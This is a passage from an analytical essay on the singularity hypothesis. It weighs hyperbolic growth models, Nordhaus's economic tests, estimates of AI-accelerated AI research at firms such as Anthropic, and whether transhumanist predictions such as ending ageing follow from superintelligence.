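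Demographers had objected from the start that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). This is Ord's argument about generation time, applied to people. Another critic, Harold Dorn, wrongly predicted in 1962 that events would prove the forecast unreliable in record time. The historian Alan MacEachern, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), says that in the 1970s and 1980s the formula did better than most demographers' forecasts. The population did not fall behind the curve until about 1993.

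The growth rates show the failure much earlier. Actual growth hovered around 2.1% a year from 1963 to 1971 and then declined, while the formula required it to keep rising. By the mid-1970s the population was growing more slowly than the formula required. The total stayed above the curve for almost two more decades only because it was already above it. In 1987 Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The title was accurate, but growth that year was 1.8% and the formula required 2.5%. The growth rate is a better test of whether a hyperbola still holds than the total, which can look right long after the acceleration has ended.

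The acceleration ended because people chose to have fewer children. Pielke's *Doomsday Friday* (2026) attributes this to rising incomes, more schooling and the move to cities. The birth rate is now just under half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Von Foerster and his colleagues had calculated that a cut of about half would stop population growth, but the population is still rising because people now live longer.

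Pielke partly defends the forecast because it was conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. It therefore showed that the trend had to break within a lifetime. That conclusion is sound, though people usually draw nearly the opposite one from a steep curve.

The date was less certain than its margin of error suggested. *End of the world in 2026?* notes that a curve reaching infinity around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99, also fits reasonably well. The published margin covered only errors in the data, and assumed that the curve was the right kind and would continue to apply.

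### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil bases his law of accelerating returns on a much longer record. A chart in *The Singularity Is Near* covers milestones from the early history of life to the personal computer. It plots the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone occurred, with both axes logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, which Kurzweil takes as evidence that first evolution and then technology have been speeding up all along.

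Kurzweil combined fifteen lists of events to avoid the charge that he had picked convenient ones. His sources included the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Combining lists reduces the influence of any one person's choices, but the compilers all looked back from roughly the same moment and knew far more about recent centuries than about the distant past. Printing, the telephone and the computer can each be a separate entry, while a single entry may cover tens of millions of years of animal evolution.

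The way the chart is drawn adds to the effect. If a list has events from 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, the gaps between them are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years. Each gap is 90% of the time between the earlier event and today, so the points form a straight line. Anyone who picks about as many events from the last hundred years as from the nine hundred before that will get a similar line, whatever the events are. A list made the same way in the year 1000 would have shown history speeding up towards that year.

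The trend in the chart is at least partly real, because milestones at equal intervals would have produced a flat line. Technology almost certainly changes faster now than in the Stone Age, when some kinds of tools stayed much the same for hundreds of thousands of years. But the gaps between milestones measure the pace of change only if all the milestones are equally important, and nobody knows how to compare the importance of the first flowering plants with that of the telephone.

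The chart cannot provide a date for the singularity either. If every gap is 90% of the time left before the zero of the horizontal axis, the gaps shrink to nothing at that zero, which is the year someone drew the chart. Kurzweil bases his date of 2045 on projections of computing power instead.

### Curves that level off

The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled lists of milestones himself, argues that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential. He says real growth processes follow a logistic curve, an S-curve that rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. He fitted both kinds of curve to his milestones and preferred the logistic one, which implied that the rate of change was already near its peak and would soon begin to fall.

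Early data cannot settle this disagreement. Ord explains that one can turn exponential growth into logistic growth by subtracting a term that is tiny at first. If *A* is the quantity and *K* its ceiling, the equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*.

When *A* has reached 1% of the ceiling, it is growing at 99% of the exponential rate, and its level is only about 1% below the exponential curve. An error of 7%, like the one in the population data, would hide that difference. Yet *A* can grow only another hundredfold. Modis similarly says that, on a logistic curve, a quantity will grow only about another hundredfold from the "knee" at which Kurzweil expects growth to take off.

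This uncertainty also affects Modis's argument. If a ceiling has not yet visibly affected the data, nobody can estimate its height from them, so he needs some other reason to say that change is near its peak. A distant ceiling would also leave room for an enormous increase and, as Ord points out, a model that fits only over a limited range can still be useful within that range.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that as one approaches its limits, pressure builds to find another, which starts its own S-curve. Computing has moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Vacuum tubes stopped getting faster, but transistors continued the trend. If each technology improves computing a thousandfold and its successor is ready in time, computing can improve exponentially overall even though each technology levels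 off.

This is a good account of how computing kept improving for a century, but four successful replacements do not establish a law. For improvement to continue, each successor has to be physically possible, funded, and ready before the old technology stalls. When people landed on the Moon in 1969, extending the trend in spaceflight would have predicted large lunar bases within decades, but no new S-curve followed, mainly because governments stopped paying for one. Kurzweil's best examples also come from fields that people noticed because they kept improving, which makes replacement look more reliable than it is.

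His mechanism could even produce super-exponential growth. He observes that success in the chip industry attracts larger budgets, which speed up the next round of improvement. But the extra money has to offset a steep rise in the research effort behind Moore's law. So Thorstad's demand for evidence that fast growth will last still applies, because past S-curves are direct evidence only about the past.

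### Why growth used to accelerate

Economists have a better explanation for the population hyperbola than von Foerster's appeal to cooperation. In 1993 Michael Kremer studied population growth over the past million years and, as Ord reports, found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to the size of the population. Kremer's explanation is that more people have more ideas, and an idea such as the plough can help everyone, however many people already use it. Better technology in turn feeds more people.

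A simplified version takes two lines. Let *A* be the level of technology and *N* the population. If each person adds the same percentage to technology, *A* grows at a rate of *gN*, where *g* is a constant. If people multiply until they are back at subsistence, *N* stays proportional to *A* and so grows at the same rate:

d*N*/d*t* = *gN*².

This is almost exactly von Foerster's equation. Kremer also compared populations that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age, which gave him evidence that did not come from fitting a curve. By 1500, the regions with the most land, which could support the most people, had the most advanced technology. Eurasia and Africa led, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania.

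In Kremer's model, population growth rises with income in poor societies but falls once people are rich enough. After that point, new ideas still make people richer but no longer lead to more people who can have ideas. The model therefore explains why population followed a hyperbola for so long and then stopped doing so.

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic model to world economic output since 10,000 BCE. He included random shocks, so the model gives a range of dates when output would become infinite, rather than a single date. Karnofsky's projection of growth above 30% a year draws on this work. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than most economic models assume, not as a literal prediction.

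His data provide less independent support than they seem to. Nobody recorded world output in 10,000 BCE, so economists estimate it mainly from population, on the assumption that most people lived near subsistence. For most of history, then, the output curve is the population curve in another form. Output growth has also slowed, from about 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% a year in this century, whereas a hyperbola requires the rate to keep rising.

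Robin Hanson reads the same history as a series of separate exponentials. In his account, the world economy doubled about every thousand years under farming and about every fifteen years under industry, with a fairly abrupt change between them. Ancient data are too poor to rule out either his account or a hyperbola. If growth is hyperbolic, its rate should rise steadily, whereas in Hanson's account the rate could stay constant for centuries and then jump at a date no one could predict from the trend.

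On either reading, the record supports Karnofsky's point that growth rates have risen greatly before. World population grew by less than 0.1% a year for most of the past two thousand years and by 2% a year in the 1960s. But the record cannot show that growth rates will rise again, because that depends on whether the cause of the earlier acceleration still operates.

He argues that AI could bring the cause back. If AI systems can do research, a richer economy can build more computers and run more artificial researchers, whose ideas make the economy richer still. More computers would then have the effect that more children had before the birth rate fell. This is the strongest use of the long record because it relies on a mechanism supported by evidence. But the conclusion depends on facts about AI that cannot be learned from population estimates, such as how well AI can replace human researchers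 and how fast ideas get harder to find.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus took a different approach in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), asking what economic statistics should look like as a singularity draws near. He started from a model, summarised in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, in which the number of workers stays constant and technology makes capital (machines, buildings and software) 10% more productive every year. When capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use about 1.25% more of it relative to labour. Because that figure is above 1, capital takes a growing share of income as it gets cheaper. The fixed number of workers then limits the economy less and less, so growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation stays the same. If the figure were below 1, labour would remain a bottleneck.

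The model implies several observable trends. The results below are for the United States. The first comes from *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the version Nordhaus published in 2021. The others come from Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy*, which covers the 2015 version.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
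| Productivity grows faster and faster | No, its growth was slowing |
| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages at an accelerating rate | No |
| The stock of capital rises rapidly relative to output | No |
| Capital's share of national income rises | Yes, modestly |
| Information capital, such as software, becomes a larger part of all capital | Yes, but it was still only 6–7% |

*Failed Singularity Model* counts four of six predictions as rejected, and Futurism counts two of seven as met, so two predictions held in each count. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and in the 2021 version he did not expect it before 2100.

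These tests are more informative than a fitted curve because each one could fail separately and show which part of the account is wrong. Their weakness is that they are designed to detect gradual change. If AI became able to do most jobs within a few years, the statistics of 2015 would have given little warning. A software-driven intelligence explosion could also be well under way inside a few companies before it visibly affected national productivity. One commenter on the forum post counted the tests as about two separate pieces of evidence against an early singularity, because several of them overlap. Based on economic arguments alone, the commenter would put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but would still allow a meaningful chance of an early one.

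The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now repeats the exercise every month in *Tracking the economic singularity*. It uses six indicators from Nordhaus's 2021 paper, with fixed rules for deciding whether each one shows evidence of a take-off and how strong that evidence is. Fixed rules make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. The lab warns that even if every indicator pointed to a take-off, this would be consistent with explosive growth but would not prove that it was coming.

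Investment has changed dramatically since Nordhaus wrote. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, by Wachter and Wachter, reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and that forecasters expected roughly twice as much in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Wachter and Wachter calculate that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7-fold to justify the spending. They then consider a two-year period with a 50% chance each year of another rise of the same size.

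Such spending is better evidence that the firms expect a boom than their public statements are, because it costs them money. But it is evidence only of what they expect, and investors have been wrong about real revolutions before. In the 1840s British investors put huge sums into railways, and many lost their money even though railways did transform the country. The spending will raise the share of information capital, one of the two tests that already pointed towards a singularity. The productivity test will show whether the expected gains have arrived.

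## What do measurements of AI-assisted AI research show?

The most direct evidence about an intelligence explosion comes from AI research itself rather than from national statistics. It bears on three claims. The weakest is that AI speeds up AI research, creating a feedback loop. A stronger claim is that AI progress as a whole has accelerated. The strongest is that the feedback loop has become a runaway, with each gain bringing the next one sooner even if the companies add no people or computers.

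### Estimates from the history of software

In the standard model of research, software progress can speed itself up once research is fully automated if the returns to research, *r*, exceed 1. Economists estimate *r* from periods when research effort and software efficiency both grew at steady rates. In those periods, the extra effort just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort.

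Tadepalli (2026) estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that each year AI software became about 2.5 times as efficient and research staff grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their continuous growth rates, 0.92 and 0.86, gives an *r* of 1.07. This means each doubling of research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the twofold gain needed to sustain the pace of progress.

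He compares this with earlier work by Erdil and colleagues (2024) on computer chess, Davidson and Houlden (2025) on computer vision, and Ho and Whitfill (2025) on vision and language models.

| Source | Software | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
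| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

The top and bottom rows imply very different growth. Suppose that AI does all the research, λ is 1, and efficiency starts out growing at a rate that would double it in a year. With the chess estimate, efficiency is 3.4 times its starting level after two years and less than six times after three. With the language-model estimate, the only one whose range lies entirely above 1, efficiency is 9.5 times its starting level after two years and, according to the equation, becomes infinite soon after the third.

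Tadepalli's figure may also be too high, because he counts only staff as research effort. The companies' computing power for experiments grew over the same period, and if some of the progress came from that growth, the staff's work accounts for less of it.

Small choices of method can move an estimate across much of this range. *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's defence of the singularity hypothesis, used figures from Erdil and colleagues. A reader noticed that the draft gave *r* for linear programming, a standard optimisation method, as 1.51, although he found a median of 1.08 in the original table. A misplaced decimal point had also changed the bottom of the range from 0.82 to 0.082. Kirk-Giannini accepted that there were two errors, but said he had meant to use a simpler calculation from the same table because he distrusted the more complex one.

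Another, more basic objection to the draft was that copies of one AI researcher are worth less than the same number of different people. If a company employed only copies of one engineer, they would all have her blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied that the copies could work on different tasks and learn different things, and that a company hiring ever more engineers has to accept weaker ones. The historical data cannot settle this disagreement, because people did nearly all of the research they cover.

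### Would automated researchers run out of computing power?

Even a high *r* might not matter if AI researchers had to wait for computers to run their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily companies can replace computing power with research labour. They used 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, from 2014 to 2024, to examine how the mix of computers and staff changed as computing got cheaper relative to wages.

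The elasticity of substitution is roughly the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If it is above 1, a company short of computing power can largely make up for the shortage with more labour, for instance by designing its experiments more carefully. If it is below 1, the shortage will eventually hold the research back, however many researchers there are.

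Whitfill and Wu got both answers from the same data. The elasticity was 2.58 when they treated raw computing power as the input, and −0.10 when they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results differ because computing became much cheaper while the largest models grew so fast that each experiment at that scale became more expensive.

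If the first figure is right, an *r* above 1 is enough for an explosion. If the second is right, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves (a β below 0), which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither figure deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on computing power for research, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, because a news report had given that ratio of spending for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, but the second calculation depends on how that number changes.

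The main question is whether experiments must get larger as the largest models do, and Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models, and more research might improve those predictions.

Tadepalli examines a different shortage, that of the computers that run the AI researchers. He separates two kinds of progress that the standard model combines. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power does on tasks that AI can already perform, while capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually hold back everything else, while if only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks without more AI workers. An explosion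 in his model requires returns above 1 for both.

Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He infers from how long people take on METR's tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. He attributes just under half of the growth in time horizons to better software, which gives capability returns of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency returns are 1.07, as shown in the table above.

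He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, and 49% of them produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Companies could therefore reduce the uncertainty considerably by publishing better data on how quickly their models become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. The simulations leave out any shortage of computing power for experiments, so they cannot resolve the question that Whitfill and Wu raised.

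Better hardware might relieve such shortages. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026), in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, model an economy in which progress in one field of research helps others. According to Chan and colleagues, the model shows that automating both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion despite bottlenecks, if automation advances fast enough. This result is theoretical, and nobody yet has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

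### How much does AI help researchers now?

Measuring AI's present contribution should be easier than predicting its future one, but the answers run from a slowdown to a twelvefold speed-up.

METR (2026) reports an experiment from early 2025 in which AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer over their tasks, with a range of 2% to 39%. In a later study, returning developers took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but both ranges include no effect. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment.

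Surveys give higher figures. In a May 2026 survey, also by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, though the reported increase in the value of the work was only 1.4- to 2-fold. Respondents estimated in retrospect that the gain in value was 1.3-fold in March 2025, around the time the experiment was finding a slowdown. This contrast is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed, although the two results are not strictly comparable.

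Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A July note by METR (2026) uses a standard economic formula to estimate the effect on research. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else got faster, eight times as much code would multiply research output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

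Anthropic also suggested that its Mythos model had made staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains why this is hard to believe. Taken literally, the claim means that AI is as useful as having every technical employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. By October 2026, employees in informal polls were reporting a twelvefold gain. METR gave those polls very little weight, and it had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse questions (METR, 2026).

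Records of completed work are better evidence than opinions. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Tom's Hardware describes an internal test of how much each new Claude model can speed up training code. The speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. Faster training code directly helps build the next model, so this is a small-scale version of Good's loop. However, the figures come from Anthropic itself, which released them days after filing to sell shares to the public.

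In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam cites OpenAI records showing that the company's models succeeded without help 86% of the time on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They reached 80% reliability only for tasks of about 15 minutes. On METR's tests, by contrast, Anthropic's Mythos Preview could do three-hour coding tasks with the same reliability. Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ, but a gap this large suggests that clean, self-contained tests overstate how much real research AI can do alone.

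The OpenAI figures also cast doubt on Tadepalli's estimate of capability. The 15-minute figure is an average for January to July 2026, and the figure for July alone was about the same. If the length of real research tasks that AI could handle had been doubling every 131 days, July's figure should have been about 1.6 times the average. Researchers may have given the newer models harder work. If they didn't, progress on METR's tasks is a poor guide to progress in automating research.

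AI writes most of the leading companies' code and improves the programs that train its successors, so a feedback loop exists. Its strength is far less certain, and the larger estimates come mostly from the weaker methods.

### Has progress accelerated?

As recently as November 2025, El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that progress was smooth and getting more expensive. He noted that annual spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while annual gains on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU gains are a poor measure of acceleration, because scores stop at 100% and gains have to shrink near the top.

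Broader measures gave a different result within months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, but the cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented that method, so capabilities can accelerate without AI doing the research.

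The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam cites Epoch's rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 130 days, almost exactly METR's own figure. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend, but one model is not enough to establish a new trend.

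Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had made a similar point about Mythos in the spring. He added that its jump may have come from an unusually large amount of training, which Anthropic could not keep increasing at that rate.

The most important study of this question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year.

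METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which counts against Todd's alternative explanation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, later cast further doubt on it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had been the main source of recent progress. He still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

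METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI would account for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without it would have been about 1.2. By this estimate, AI was making the company's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. This is far below the twelvefold gain that employees reported, but both figures could be right if researchers do their own work much faster and then wait for experiments, computers or one another.

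Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises several reasons METR gave for caution. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress in general ability. The earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would make the new one look faster by comparison. After allowing for such problems, METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI may improve at the measurable tasks of AI research without improving as much at other valuable work.

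Outsiders also cannot check the most important part of the analysis, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the media artist and critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) notes that METR has close ties to the industry and that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

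These are fair reasons to discount the 80%, but they don't show it is too high. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, though they give it free use of their models. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

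The evidence for acceleration at Anthropic is therefore good, but the evidence that AI caused most of it is weaker. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who saw only the results for public models could reasonably argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The unreleased models make that interpretation much less likely. Public tests may also become less useful, because the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

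### Is AI research like mathematics?

AI can go quickly from useless to superhuman, as it has in mathematics. In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, confirmed the result (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

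The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, argues that wherever people can check answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice, it has gone from worse than most humans to better than the best within a few years. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Patel thinks AI research will follow the same course because its results can also be checked, and much of it consists of persistently trying ideas and connecting neighbouring fields, which current models do well. He expects each automated researcher to do roughly fifty times as much work a week as a person, because it would work about ten times as fast and never stop.

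His argument is strong for the parts of AI research that are easy to check, such as making training code run faster. It is weaker for the rest, because a failed idea uses up much more time and computing power in AI research than in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given its model about 4,000. A success rate of about 9% is excellent when a computer can check many of the proofs, but it would be far too low if every failure used up a large training run. Such runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and fifty times as much thinking would not by itself shorten them.

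Patel's argument depends on whether small, quick experiments reliably predict what will work in the largest models, a question Whitfill and Wu could not answer. If the experiments do, AI research resembles mathematics and AI can practise on it endlessly. Otherwise, automated researchers will have more ideas than they can test.

Checking is harder in economics. Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?* describes a project in which AI agents wrote 1,000 papers evaluating government policies. An AI checker found at least one severe error in 842 of them. In a separate check of 100 papers accepted by leading journals, about one in ten had a grave error. The comparison is unfair to the AI, because those journals reject most submissions, but the gap is much too large to be consistent with skill at proofs carrying over automatically.

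When experiments are expensive, researchers also need good judgement about which ones to run, and models have done poorly on direct tests of this judgement. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would do at least as well as that model about once in 25 attempts. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, and reported that two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

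In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

Both tests are small, and neither measures judgement in the research that most directly improves AI models. Chan and colleagues cite other work in which AI was sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. Still, the models that did poorly on *TASTE* were setting records elsewhere, so judgement does not seem to improve automatically with skill in coding and mathematics. People can supply that judgement for now, but they would then remain a bottleneck.

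### Is the loop strong enough to run away?

Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If its strength works like the reproduction number of a chain reaction, each 1% gain in AI now leads to a further gain of 0.1% to 0.2%, then a still smaller one, and so on. The later gains would total only 11% to 25% of the original gain.

When he wrote in September 2026, one of his reasons was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. Since METR's report, that reason no longer holds, at least for Anthropic. His other reasons still do: AI completes only short stretches of research without help, and further progress requires ever more money and computing power. He also admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

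Naam and METR can both be right, because METR measured how much AI helps and Naam estimated how fast that help grows compared with the difficulty of research. Suppose AI makes research 60% faster this year and the next models raise that to 70%, but the remaining problems are 20% harder. Progress would then slow even though AI helps more, and a company would have to hire more people or buy more computers to keep up its pace.

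The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. In Smith's summary of their analysis, AI progress has accelerated, but each further unit of progress has required more research spending, and ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As with computer chips, ideas getting harder to find (a β above 0) rules out a runaway only if β is also larger than λ. Most estimates of *r* for AI software imply that β is smaller than λ, though not by a safe margin.

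Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation from existing data and found that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seemed to be getting stronger. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains had not reached that threshold and think newer systems are probably approaching it. They calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else interfered.

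None of the measurements shows a runaway. METR's result compares the pace in two periods, and a one-time jump to a faster steady pace would produce the same two numbers as the start of a continuing rise. Anthropic's staff and computing power were also growing throughout, so the data cannot show what the loop would do without them. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but the extrapolation holds only if the rise continues. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

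Smith thinks this dispute matters less than it seems to, because AI went from failing at addition to solving famous open problems in about three years, and nobody calls that an intelligence explosion. METR's figures support him, because if Anthropic kept up its doubled pace for four years without accelerating further, it would make as much progress as in eight years at the old rate. That could satisfy the weak version of the singularity hypothesis without a runaway.

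## Do transhumanist predictions follow from a singularity?

If AI becomes superintelligent, whether or not the feedback loop runs away, many transhumanists expect an end to ageing, mind uploading (moving a person's mind from a brain to a computer), a merger of people with machines, and material abundance for nearly everyone. Chalmers lists "a cure for all known diseases" and "an end to poverty" among the potential benefits of an intelligence explosion. But a superintelligence is only a system that is very good at intellectual tasks, so each prediction needs further steps.

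The table lists the main ones. An assumed step is one that proponents usually take for granted.

| Prediction | Technical steps | Philosophical steps | Assumed steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| End to ageing | AI finds treatments that repair the body faster than it wears out; trials confirm that they work | None | The AI works for people's benefit; people can get the treatments |
| Uploading | Scanners record a brain in enough detail; a computer reproduces how it works | The upload is conscious; it is the same person | The AI works for people's benefit |
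| Merger | Implants safely connect healthy brains to AI; enhanced people keep up with AI | The person survives as machinery takes over more of the thinking | The AI works for people's benefit |
| Abundance | AI and robots do nearly all work; energy and materials stay cheap | None | The AI works for people's benefit; its owners share the output |

All four predictions assume that the AI works for people's benefit. According to Thorstad, the hypothesis's supporters expect that AI could upload everyone if all goes well and make humanity extinct if all goes badly. Superintelligence alone therefore gives no more reason to believe the hopeful predictions than the opposite ones.

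Abundance depends heavily on politics. If output rose tenfold and the whole increase went to the owners of the machines, everyone else would be no richer, and many would have lost their wages. Some goods, such as houses on a particular beach, would also stay scarce however much the machines produced.

Merging with superintelligent machines appeals to Chalmers because he dislikes the alternatives, which are living apart from them or living beside them as inferiors. But brain tissue is slow, so he thinks people who wanted to match the machines would probably have to give up their biological brains eventually. A complete merger would therefore be a gradual form of uploading, and it raises the same questions about whether the person survives. An implant that only improved memory would avoid those questions, but its user would soon fall behind the machines.

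### Ageing and escape velocity

The best-known argument that people alive today might escape old age relies on "longevity escape velocity". In the popular version, people reach it when medical progress adds more than a year to their remaining life expectancy every year. *Escape Velocity*, by the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey (2004), defined it through death rates. At the ages when most people die, the chance of dying within a year rises by about 10% with each year of age. If death rates at every age also fell by about 10% a year, a person's risk of dying would stay roughly constant as they grew older.

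Suppose a 75-year-old has a 3% chance of dying this year and a 76-year-old has a 3.3% chance. If the risk at age 76 falls to about 3% by the time the younger person reaches it, her risk will not have risen with age. If it stayed at 3% a year, she would live about 33 more years on average.

De Grey expected that treatments adding 30% to healthy life would give people about 20 more years, during which researchers could develop the next treatments. He calculated that if death rates kept falling by 10% a year, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. But the fall would have to continue for a very long time. After 50 years, death rates at every age would be about 1/200 of their original level.

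Death rates among older Americans are currently falling at between a fifth and a third of the rate de Grey's definition requires. *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reports one-year falls of 2.0% at ages 65–74, 1.9% at ages 75–84 and 3.2% at 85 and over. The rate for people aged 25–34 fell by 15.9%, but few people of that age die of ageing.

Life expectancy gives a similar result. According to *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026), a 65-year-old American can expect 19.7 more years at current death rates, and a 70-year-old 16.0. Each year of ageing therefore reduces remaining life expectancy by about nine months rather than twelve, because the average at 70 excludes people who died in their late sixties. The popular threshold, a gain of one year in life expectancy per year, is slightly too strict at this age. Even so, life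 expectancy at 65 rose by only 0.2 years in 2024, and it would have to rise almost four times as fast to offset ageing.

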